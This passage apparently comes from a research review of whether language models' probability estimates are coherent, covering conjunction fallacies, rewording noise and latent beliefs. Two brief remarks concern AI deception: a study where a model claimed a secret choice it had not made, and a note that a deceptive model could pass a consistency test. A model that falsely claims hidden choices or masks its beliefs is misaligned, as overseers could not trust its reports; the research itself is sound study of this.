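Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the general premise on data that really are exchangeable, such as a series of patients who either recover or don't. Suppose 30 of 50 patients have recovered. A Bayesian who initially considered all recovery rates equally likely will give the next patient a 31/52 chance of recovering, or about 60%. If she first imagines that patient's outcome, she will give the following patient a 32/53 chance if the imagined patient recovers and a 31/53 chance if not. The average of these two predictions, weighted by the probability of each imagined outcome, is exactly 31/52.

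Imagined patients add no information, so they can't change her average prediction. This is the martingale property, and every Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data has it.

Falck and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models a series of observations and had them continue it. After 50 zeros and ones, most models satisfied the martingale property over the next 25 values, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over the next 100 values. When the data came from a bell curve, all the models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both violated it in a diagnostic task written in words.

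Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such failures rule out exact Bayesian inference, but argue that a model's predictions can still be close to Bayesian ones. They measured the difference in bits of log loss, where predicting a fair coin toss has a loss of one bit. After 256 zeros and ones, the losses of two Qwen2.5 models were only 0.02 and 0.01 bits higher than those of Bayesian predictions, once the researchers had slightly adjusted the models' predictions to avoid probabilities near zero. The models' predictions were also closer to Bayesian predictions than to the raw frequencies.

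The property may also hold better later in a series of answers than at the start. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its probabilities for the options drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues note that this stability is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't prove it. If the result carries over to probability estimates, the answers that Zhu and Griffiths collected come from the unstable stage, because each was the first answer to a new prompt.

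These experiments show that next-word prediction doesn't guarantee Bayesian inference, even for simple data. They don't test whether a model's probabilities for related events are consistent with each other. A model could approximate Bayesian inference well in some tasks, but researchers would have to establish this separately for questions about rain or elections.

### Incoherence without random output

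Repeating a question at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer each time. Zhu and Griffiths tested models at temperatures 0 and 1 and reported the same pattern of deviations for all model variants. Incoherence that remains when words aren't drawn at random isn't output noise, so averaging repeated answers won't remove it. It must come from the latent distribution or a fixed part of the readout, such as the effect of a particular wording.

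Li and colleagues measured this more directly in Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from one by 0.064 on average, about five times what the small differences between repeated runs would produce.

Like people, Jev gave probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels that added up to more than 1, averaging 1.14. The noise model can produce this sum with a d of 0.14, but it then predicts that the probabilities for the three negated statements will average 62%. They averaged about 67%, as coherence requires. Jev therefore overestimated single labels without underestimating their negations to match, so misreading at one fixed rate can't explain the pattern.

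### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the questions from the 2020 election study. They ran it 553 times at a temperature of 1, each time starting with a description of one human participant's age, gender, education and home state. In each run, GPT-5 answered 78 questions as if it didn't know the result, which gave 43,134 estimates in total.

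GPT-5's estimates for Biden and Trump winning the same state added up to 100% with an average error of 0.004 percentage points. Since GPT-5 answered in whole numbers, at most about seven of the 1,659 pairs can have had a different sum. The sum of its estimates for the four possible outcomes in two states differed from 100% by about 0.1 points on average, compared with 125 points for people.

GPT-5 committed the conjunction fallacy in 18.8% of its judgments, almost always by rating a conjunction as more likely than just one of its parts. It rated only about one conjunction in 1,000 as more likely than both parts, while people did so for about one in five. It also rated 18.7% of disjunctions as less likely than at least one part. Runs with larger conjunction errors had larger disjunction errors (a correlation of 0.97), but the correlation among people was only 0.03.

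Imannezhad and colleagues concluded that one mechanism causes both kinds of error. They thought this mechanism resembled the 2011 quantum model, which allows single fallacies but not double ones. They also warned that the correlation might be an artefact of the low error rates.

The complement rule could produce the correlation by itself, because every "or" event in the study is the opposite of an "and" event. Suppose GPT-5 gives Biden a 65% chance of winning Michigan but gives a 68% chance that Biden wins Michigan and Trump wins Missouri, which is a conjunction fallacy of three points. If its probabilities for opposite events add up to 100%, it must give Trump a 35% chance of winning Michigan and a 32% chance that Trump wins Michigan or Biden wins Missouri, which is a disjunction fallacy of three points. The two errors would then be the same size regardless of what caused them.

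The shortage of double fallacies doesn't require a quantum explanation either. On average, GPT-5 gave Biden about a 70% chance of winning Michigan and Trump about a 91% chance of winning Missouri. If its latent probabilities are coherent and close to these averages, the chance of both is between 61% and 70%. An error of a few points could raise the estimate for the conjunction above the one for Michigan, but only an error of more than 20 points could raise it above the one for Missouri as well. Imannezhad and colleagues considered GPT-5's answers too uniform to be caused by noise, but small errors would be enough to produce single fallacies in pairs like this.

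### Answers within view

To imitate human working memory, the researchers also included GPT-5's last seven questions and answers with each new question. The six questions about single states always came first, so when GPT-5 had to estimate Trump's chance in Ohio, the prompt still contained any estimate it had already given for Biden in Ohio. GPT-5 then only had to subtract that estimate from 100.

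The estimates for single states then dropped out of the prompt one by one, and none remained by the eighth question about two states. So GPT-5 was almost perfect on the rule it could check against its earlier answers, but it broke the conjunction rule, for which the relevant answers were usually missing. Imannezhad and colleagues expected the length of this window to have only a minor effect, but they didn't vary it.

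In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that language models' probabilities can be much more consistent when the models can see their earlier answers. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B for probabilities of related future events, and checked whether a bookmaker could exploit the answers for a sure profit. When each question went to a separate chat, the bookmaker could do this in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions were in one chat, the bookmaker could do it in 10% of scenarios for Gemini and in one of 30 for Gemma.

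Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but don't carry a shared set of beliefs from one chat to another. Coherence within a chat is therefore weak evidence for a coherent latent distribution, because a model can achieve it by making new answers fit the old ones. The separate prompts that Zhu and Griffiths used are a harder test, which may partly explain why their results differ from GPT-5's.

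Knowledge of the election result doesn't seem to explain GPT-5's low error rates. On average, GPT-5 favoured Trump in Georgia, which Biden won. When Imannezhad and colleagues repeated the task with 100 of the personas and unnamed candidates in the 2028 election, the rates were even lower, at 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions. The rates also didn't clearly depend on the personas' age, gender or education.

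In *OptimismBench* (2026), five recent models broke the conjunction rule in 0–10% of cases, although Potash found that coherence on another rule still varied about 4.5-fold across seven current models. Zhu and Griffiths had taken the agreement between their four models as a sign that human-like incoherence is inherent in next-word prediction. The newer models also predict the next word, so their much lower rates of conjunction errors count against this view. Any general explanation would also have to account for the reasoning that many of them write out before answering.

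### Scatter within a model and between people

Newer models also give much steadier answers than groups of people. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) compiled 210 questions about everyday events, such as how likely it is that crops perished after a drought. Between 25 and 30 people rated each likelihood from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each answered every question 30 times.

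The models' answers almost always varied less than people's. People disagreed most about events with middling ratings, while the models rarely gave middling ratings. Kamath and colleagues see this as a sign of overconfidence. But nobody knows the correct probabilities for these questions, and according to the noise model, people's answers are too close to the middle. A language model could therefore give more extreme answers than people and still be more accurate.

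Kamath and colleagues tried to increase the variation in models' answers to 30 of the questions. At higher temperatures, models often produced endless random text before they reached the human level of variation. Giving a model a different persona for each answer had little effect, and more reasoning didn't significantly change the median answer to any question. In a preliminary test, Claude Opus 4.6 typically gave the same number all 30 times, mostly without any visible reasoning.

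The written reasoning looks a little like sampling. Kamath and colleagues read 100 examples and found alternative outcomes in 90 of them. For a flat bicycle tyre, one model listed pumping it up, replacing it or taking it to a shop. But if a model generated ten independent cases of an event with a 50% chance and reported the percentage in which the event happened, its answers would have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. A model that gives nearly the same number every time must be generating much the same cases each time, or not basing the number on a count.

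In the comparison with people, the human spread includes lasting differences of opinion as well as the noise in each person's answers, because each person rated a question only once. The 30 answers from a model all come from one system. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) draws the same distinction and treats the variation between a model's runs as noise around one fixed judgment.

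Suppose people's settled opinions on a question have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each person's answers vary around their own opinion with a standard deviation of 10. If each person answers once, the answers will have a variance of 400 + 100 = 500. A model whose answers also have a standard deviation of 10 points is as noisy as each person, but its variance is 100, only a fifth of the human variance.

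Other comparisons also don't show whether a model is more or less noisy than one person. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers for the same persona was 12% of the variance among real people that personas don't explain. The figure ranged from 4.5% for life satisfaction to 31.5% for loyalty towards leaders. Models also differ greatly in how much their answers vary. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated answers from GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability found among people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus.

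A fair comparison would need the same people to answer the same questions several times. Kamath and colleagues had new participants rate 30 of the questions, and the average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original ones. This confirms that the averages are reliable, but it doesn't measure how much any one person's rating would change.

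## Wording noise and lasting inconsistency in language models

Random errors in a model's answers should average out over repeated runs and different wordings, so any incoherence that remains must come from a biased readout or from the latent distribution. Potash applied this reasoning to seven current models in October 2026.

### Comparing an answer with its parts

The test uses the law of total probability, which builds up the probability of an event X from the possible states z of something else:

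P(X) = sum over all z of P(z) × P(X given z)

In one problem, X is the closure of a textile plant. The prompt contains reports from three sources, their track records, and how often careful and careless sources are right. The model has to infer whether one of the sources, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is careful. The correct probability that it is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and a 37.4% chance if it isn't, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which is also the correct direct answer.

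Potash asked for each of these five probabilities in a separate call, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The residual is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the recomposed one. If a model got the four parts right but gave the plant a 40% chance of closing, its residual would be 0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a difference of about 2.5 percentage points.

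Other problems asked which fault a pump had, or whether a claim with several parts was true. Some stated every probability, while others used only words such as "usually". Potash designed the test with Scientist AI in mind. The system, proposed by the research organisation LawZero, would combine probabilities in this way and so inherit any inconsistency between them.

### Subtracting the noise

For some of the problems, Potash asked every question in three wordings, which gives three residuals per problem. Their variance measures the rewording noise. Their mean is closer to the lasting inconsistency, but it still contains some noise, because the average of three independent errors has a third of the variance of one. The correction subtracts that third:

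Persistent incoherence² = average of the squared means − (average variance)/3

Suppose two models, A and B, each answer two problems and produce these residuals:

| Model and problem | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first problem | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| A, second problem | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.03 |
| B, first problem | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
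| B, second problem | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.07 |

Both models have an average absolute residual of 0.25. For A, the squared means average (0.09 + 0.04)/2 = 0.065. Subtracting a third of the variance, 0.01, leaves 0.055, so A's persistent incoherence is √0.055, or about 0.23. For B, the squared means average 0.005, which is less than a third of the variance (0.032), so the difference is negative and the estimate is set to zero. Asking B again in other words would bring its average close to coherence, but A would still be wrong in opposite directions on the two problems.

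### Results for seven models

The table shows the average gap between direct and recomposed answers in percentage points. Rewording noise and persistent incoherence are in log-odds.

| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
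| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.48 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were coherent to within two points on average. GLM and Gemini had similar rewording noise, but GLM's residuals scattered around zero, while many of Gemini's scattered around other values. If further wordings behaved like these three, averaging over ten wordings would reduce GLM's typical residual from 0.54 to 0.20, but Gemini's only from 0.57 to 0.32. DeepSeek was almost exactly right on most problems but consistently wrong on a few.

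The intervals for GLM and Gemini overlap, so the contrast between them is only a best estimate. The estimates of noise and persistence are based on 83 sets of answers from 57 problems. The correction also tends to overestimate true values near zero, so only intervals that exclude zero are good evidence of persistent incoherence. The intervals for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol exclude zero, although GPT-6.1 Sol's incoherence is small.

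The three wordings also differed only in their opening phrases, so a bias they share counts as persistent even if a quite different question would remove it. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence by the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts, and found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase that profit tenfold. Such details might shift a model's average answer, much as earlier survey questions shift which considerations people sample. On the other hand, some of what Potash calls rewording noise may be ordinary variation between runs, because each wording was used only once per question.

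### Errors that differ between problems

Almost all the persistent incoherence was specific to particular problems, so no fixed correction would remove it. When a model's direct answer for a claim with several parts is higher than the recomposed one, the model may be overestimating conjunctions, as people often do. Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give higher direct answers, but Gemini tended to give lower ones. Potash concluded that the failures probably come from each model's training rather than from a shared heuristic.

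The models had little trouble with one-part problems that stated every probability. When the pump problems used only words, the average residual was still small, at 0.08 for Gemini and 0.11 for Haiku. For verbally described claims with several parts, the averages were 0.64 and 0.80, so verbal descriptions alone weren't the main difficulty. A residual of 0.80 is the difference between 50% and 69%.

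A model can be incoherent even when its answers to the component questions contain no noise. In one example, a table listed 300 batteries from two production lines, and the question was how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly. DeepSeek's answers about each line separately were all correct and combine to the right answer, 60.5%, but it answered 67%. It had apparently answered a different question, since 67% is the proportion that kept their capacity among batteries that technicians had charged slowly, most of which came from the more durable line.

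Persistent incoherence doesn't rule out a coherent latent distribution, because a biased readout can also cause it. The Bayesian sampler pulls every probability toward one half, including conditional ones. With d = 0.1, it would turn the correct direct answer for the textile plant into 34.6%, but the parts would combine to 33.5%. For an event with two possible underlying states, the recomposed answer exceeds the direct one by:

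d(1 − 2d)(1 − 2P(z))(P(X given z) − P(X given not z))

This difference can be positive or negative, so the sampler also predicts incoherence that varies between problems and persists when they are reworded. But the effect is usually small. If z has a probability of 30% and raises the chance of X by 50 points, the gap is 1.6 points when d is 0.1, or about 0.06 in log-odds near 50%. Gemini's persistent incoherence is more than four times as large. A stronger pull wouldn't increase the gap much, since d(1 − 2d) can't exceed 0.125. Researchers could test the formula directly by checking whether it predicts the sign of each residual.

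### Accuracy and reasoning length

Less coherent answers were also less accurate. Within each model, the correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was two to five times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1.

Part of this link is arithmetic, because if a model's direct answer is 50% and its recomposed answer is 70%, at least one must be wrong by 10 points or more. The poker study avoided this problem by measuring coherence and accuracy on different questions, but Potash used the same answers for both. The residual can still serve as a warning when nobody knows the correct answer, though it doesn't show which of the two answers to trust. Among problems with large residuals, the recomposed answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku.

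Longer reasoning didn't predict greater coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and DeepSeek, which wrote more than 30 times as much, came third. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each problem within each model. Wordings that led to longer reasoning produced residuals about as large as the others, with correlations between reasoning length and residual size of −0.08 to 0.13.

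Reasoning can still improve accuracy. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B a problem about classifying an invented protein. The probability it gave the most likely class was 64% without reasoning and 97%, the correct figure, with reasoning. That result compares some reasoning with none. Potash's result is about differences in reasoning length that arose on their own, since he didn't make any model reason for longer on the same question.

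### One conversation or several

In the experiments by Filbry and colleagues, a bookmaker could usually exploit probabilities from separate chats but rarely those from a single chat. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026. In another chat, it gave an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75%. Rewording a question also changed the model's answer. It gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures".

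Some of these differences may be noise, because the researchers drew the answers at a temperature of 0.7 and counted even tiny mismatches. They took the overall result to mean that models don't carry beliefs from one chat to another, but separate calls don't always produce inconsistent answers. In Potash's experiment, the probabilities for the possible states typically added up to within two points of 100%. His prompts contained all the evidence, so a model could work out consistent answers each time, whereas questions about the Donbas leave much more to judgment.

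Within a chat, a model might draw all its answers from one latent distribution that the conversation somehow keeps stable. But Filbry and colleagues left every earlier question and answer in the prompt, so the model could also have made its new answers consistent with the old ones.

Related experiments show how much a model's answer can depend on text already in the prompt. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply "DONE". When they later asked for the choice, its answers were spread over the ten options. When the prompt contained a secret choice, the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. The reply "DONE" was therefore no evidence that the model had made a choice, though it might still be able to keep a hidden choice in other circumstances.

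Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, directly tested how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. He inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked a different question about chess, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. In 21 of 22 open-weight models, the inserted word changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the remaining model, which was very small, the change was 71 points.

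Depending on the model, a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely for between 12% and 100% of question pairs, so the effect wasn't simple copying. In one model, this share rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong told it to act as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. The survey version is also harder to interpret because it asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult, and an earlier answer could be a reasonable clue to what that adult thinks.

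These experiments used pairs of yes/no questions whose answers didn't have to obey a rule of probability. They show that an earlier answer can change a later one, but not that this is why Gemini's probabilities were coherent within a chat. Researchers could test this by inserting a false probability. If a model usually gives an event a 50% chance, they could change its earlier answer to 80% and then ask for the chance that the event won't happen. An answer of 20% would show that the model was fitting its new answer to the earlier one, while 50% would suggest that it was drawing on something more stable.

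### Models that return probabilities directly

Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, broke the complement rule by far more than repeat noise could explain. Li and colleagues asked it every question twice, and averaging the two answers reduced its average error only from 0.064 to 0.063.

Asking ten related questions in one request also left the average error at 0.064. Grouping the questions was evidently not enough to make the answers consistent with each other. Jev doesn't write its answers out, so it may not have had access to earlier answers when producing later ones, but its design isn't public.

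Li and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, so some of Jev's incoherence could be rewording noise. They did ask about the same event in two ways, as "not X" and as "either Y or Z" when X, Y and Z were the only possibilities. The two probabilities differed by 0.060 on average, about the same as Jev's error on the complement rule. Researchers could instead estimate one belief from many kinds of answer, as *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) does.

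Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, ran a test similar to Potash's on Jev and the open-weight model Laya, using 2,500 short texts such as requests to a digital assistant. Each model chose directly among specific labels for each text. It also chose a broad category, and then a specific label within every category. On one set of texts, about 35% of Jev's probability would have to move between categories to make its direct answers match its answers about the categories. Repeating the direct question on the same set moved less than 2%.

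Some of this may not be incoherence. When a user asked for help paying an electricity bill, Jev's direct answer was "pay bill", with a probability of 100%. The dataset files that label under "banking", but Jev put the request under "utility" and gave banking 0%, so the recomposed probability of "pay bill" was zero. Someone who didn't know how the dataset defines banking could sensibly give both answers. Joy also found that using the broad categories lowered Jev's accuracy on this set from 91% to 68% but raised Laya's from 23% to 44%, so here too the more accurate method depended on the model.

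The hardest result for a noise account to explain comes from Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*. They asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of the original version of this conjunction problem and wrongly in all 500 trials of an edited version. Its average probability for the correct option fell from about 90% to below 3%.

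Errors that favour neither direction can't produce this, because if the latent probabilities are coherent, such errors make the conjunction seem more probable than one of its parts at most half the time. Costello and Watts's extra noise for conjunctions can raise that rate, but it would have to affect the edited problem and not the original, which has the same logical form. Averaging over more repeats would still give the wrong answer. Jev may have done well on the original because the problem is famous, though Imperatrice and colleagues note that their results don't establish this.

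They then tried 30 more conjunction problems, which differed in subject, wording, language and how plausible the added detail was. Jev was always right on 11 of the problems and always wrong on nine, so it wasn't simply guessing, even though it was wrong in 54% of the 15,000 trials. On two problems, it was right every time with the options in one order and wrong every time with the other, so averaging over both orders would make its answers look random.

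## Recovering one belief from many answers

A model's answers can contradict each other and still depend on a single belief. Suppose a model gives a patient a 25% chance of kidney disease and recommends screening when told to screen anyone with a chance of at least 20%. It then turns down a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. The bet is worth taking at any chance above 20%, so the refusal conflicts with the other two answers. But a belief of 25% would explain all three answers if the model accepts such bets only when the chance is above 30%.

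In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder described a way to look for such a belief. They collected many kinds of answers about the same event and tested whether one hidden number could predict them all.

### Sixteen answers per case

The models judged 500 cases in each of three domains. They had to decide whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and whether one condition in a social-science experiment would produce a higher average than another.

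Nine models answered 16 separate prompts about each case. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-point scale or as a choice among ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 combined four thresholds with three framings. For a threshold of 20%, the framings were:

- Threshold: screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
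- Costs: missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one.
- Bet: win four points if the patient is ill and lose one point if not.

The bet's expected gain at probability p is 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 20%. The costs give the same threshold.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has a latent number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief in the event. The readout for a yes/no decision is:

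Log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z)

The slope β must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Each of the 13 decision prompts has its own α and β, which together set the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If that value is 20% and β is 2, a z of 10% gives a 16% chance of "yes" and a z of 30% gives a 75% chance. If β is 10 instead, those chances are below 1% and above 99%, so the decision is almost a sharp cut-off. Stated probabilities scatter around z and equal it on average.

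The researchers estimated these links from part of the data. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

### Why the link has to be simple

Without limits on the link between z and the answers, one number could account for any behaviour. Sixteen yes/no answers can form 65,536 patterns. If each pattern were assigned its own value of z, and the link mapped each value back to its pattern, the fit would be perfect even though z meant nothing.

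Statisticians who study exams face the same problem when they explain students' answers by an unobserved ability. In *Progress in Characterizing Strictly Unidimensional IRT Representations*, Junker (1990) lists three standard assumptions. Among students with the same ability, answers to different questions are independent, greater ability never makes a right answer less likely, and there are far fewer kinds of ability than questions. Junker shows that completely dropping any one of them lets the theory fit any set of right and wrong answers.

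Together, the three assumptions make the theory testable. Holland and Rosenbaum (1986), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models*, proved that if a single ability produces the answers under these assumptions, the answers must be positively related in a strong sense. For example, if a language model was less likely to accept bets on kidney disease for the patients it recommended for screening, no single belief with a rising link could explain both kinds of answer.

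Smolin and Wilder made all three assumptions. They also tried two looser versions, one with a more flexible rising curve and one with a second latent number for each case. Neither predicted the answers noticeably better.

### How well one number predicts

The main measure of success was the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For highly capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Scores were much lower for weaker models.

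A harder test used a single α and β for all framings, with the chance of "yes" depending only on how far z was above or below the instructed threshold. The researchers fitted this link to two framings or two domains and used it to predict answers in the third. For the most capable models, the predictions remained highly accurate even when both the framing and the domain were new. This is better evidence for a belief than a good fit to familiar questions, because a link that only captured patterns in the answers it was fitted to would not predict answers to new questions.

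For the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power above chance that the other answers provided together. For example, if chance is 0.50 and the other answers together scored 0.90, a stated probability that scored 0.87 would provide 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. For weak models, stated probabilities were a much poorer summary.

Weaker models also applied different thresholds to equivalent decisions, and often required a higher z to accept a bet than to act on the same threshold stated directly. These differences were largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder think the weaker models can still have a degree of belief that guides their decisions, even though they don't use it consistently as a probability.

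### A model's belief or one run's

Each of the 16 answers about a case came from a separate prompt, with its own written reasoning. The recovered number therefore reflects what those runs share, and anything specific to one run counts as noise.

Smolin and Wilder examined noise in the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about a case five times without asking it for a number, then collected five stated probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variance in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

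Suppose a model's stated probabilities for one patient have a standard deviation of 10 points, or a variance of 100. If half of that variance comes from differences in the reasoning, the average of five answers that follow the same reasoning has a variance of 50 + 50/5 = 60. If each answer follows new reasoning, the average has a variance of 100/5 = 20. Averaging answers that follow the same reasoning therefore removes much less noise than generating new reasoning for each answer.

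In a second experiment, the researchers collected all 16 answers after the same piece of reasoning. Answers from the same run usually predicted each other better than answers from different runs did, sometimes by a large margin. But answers from different runs still predicted each other considerably, so the runs shared some of their beliefs. The effect may be larger or smaller in other models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, would leave little variance to explain, because it typically gave the same number 30 times in the study by Kamath and colleagues.

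Philosophers disagree about what would hold such beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to the thread of a conversation rather than to the abstract model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that Chalmers thinks a model's behaviour varies too much across contexts for one set of beliefs to describe it. They argue that the model running in a single conversation is a strong candidate, because each new token draws on internal results from earlier tokens as well as the visible text. They also take seriously the idea that beliefs belong to a persona, the character a model adopts.

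Whether beliefs belong to the model or to a single run affects how to interpret incoherence. If they belong to the model, differences between runs are like the changing answers of Zaller and Feldman's teacher, who thought of schools in May and of big government in June. If they belong to a run, two chats that give conflicting probabilities are more like two people who disagree, and each may still be coherent.

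Averaging answers over runs doesn't guarantee that they will be coherent. The average of many coherent sets of beliefs is coherent if every question draws on the same mix of runs. But asking how likely rain is may prompt different reasoning from asking how likely rain and cold are together, so the average answers could conflict even if each run's beliefs were coherent.

### Do stated beliefs account for decisions?

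In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probability a model states could be the belief behind its decisions. They used four sets of medical cases and four model settings from 2025: GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate prompt asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

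If the stated probability contains everything the model has inferred about the patient's condition, then also knowing the model's decision should not help predict the correct diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues rejected this hypothesis for all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three settings.

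A noisy readout could produce this result without any hidden knowledge. Suppose a model's latent probability of illness is 20% for half the patients and 40% for the rest, and both figures are accurate. The model diagnoses illness only when the latent probability is 40%, but its stated probability is off by ten points in either direction. Patients with a stated probability of 30% are then an equal mixture of the two groups. Among them, 40% of those it diagnoses are ill, compared with 20% of the others, so the diagnosis adds information missing from the stated probability.

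Combining many answers should reduce this loss. In Smolin and Wilder's data, decisions by highly capable models added little information about the true outcome beyond z. But the comparison favours z because the researchers had inferred it partly from those same decisions.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations. Six others were compatible with a weaker form of this rule, and the remaining one, Llama on childhood fever, violated it.

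Without assumptions about what a model is trying to achieve, researchers can test only these two conditions from its stated probabilities and decisions. A model that satisfies both behaves like some nearly rational decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues stress that passing does not prove the model holds those beliefs, since a model capable of sophisticated deception could also pass.

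Explanations for decisions may be less reliable than predictions of them. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), models chose between options with four graded attributes. The researchers inferred each model's priorities from its choices and compared them with the results of two other, more explicit methods. The methods agreed more about which option a model would choose than about which attributes drove the choice.

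### Probabilities from a model's activations

Researchers can also look for a belief in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Jian-Qiao Zhu, Haijiang Yan and Thomas Griffiths did this in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, using Gemma-2-9b, a small open-weight model from 2024. They wrote 1,728 questions about dice, such as how likely a six-sided die is to land on 5, and paired each with a question about the opposite event, such as the die landing on a number other than 5.

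For each question, they took the final layer's activations at the last token. They trained a neural network to compress these activations into ten numbers and then reconstruct the activations from those numbers. They also trained it to turn the activations for "a 5" into those for "a number other than 5" by reversing the sign of the first of the ten numbers before reconstruction.

The researchers interpreted the first number as log-odds, because reversing the sign of an event's log-odds gives the log-odds of the opposite event. For example, log-odds of 1.1 correspond to a probability of 75%, and −1.1 to 25%. The training used neither the correct probabilities nor the ones Gemma stated.

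The table shows the results for 480 new pairs of questions about other combinations of dice. Incoherence is the average distance between one and the sum of the two probabilities in a pair.

| Source of the probabilities | Incoherence | Correlation with correct values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by Gemma | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, then normalised | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from activations | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
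| Recovered without the sign-reversal task | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. Normalising the stated probabilities made them even more coherent than the recovered ones. Normalising divides each probability by the sum of its pair, so 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.375 and 0.625. The remaining incoherence of 0.002 is what one pair out of 480 would contribute if Gemma had answered 0 to both questions, since two zeros can't be rescaled.

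Another simple correction would have done better on both measures. If p and q are the stated probabilities of an event and its opposite, (1 + p − q)/2 is a coherent estimate for the event. It turns 0.3 and 0.5 into 0.4 and 0.6. It reduces the total squared error of any incoherent pair. Given Gemma's average incoherence, it would have lowered the squared error from 0.093 to 0.088 or less. So the activations weren't needed to get coherent probabilities, but they may still show where coherence is lost.

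### Was the coherence found or imposed?

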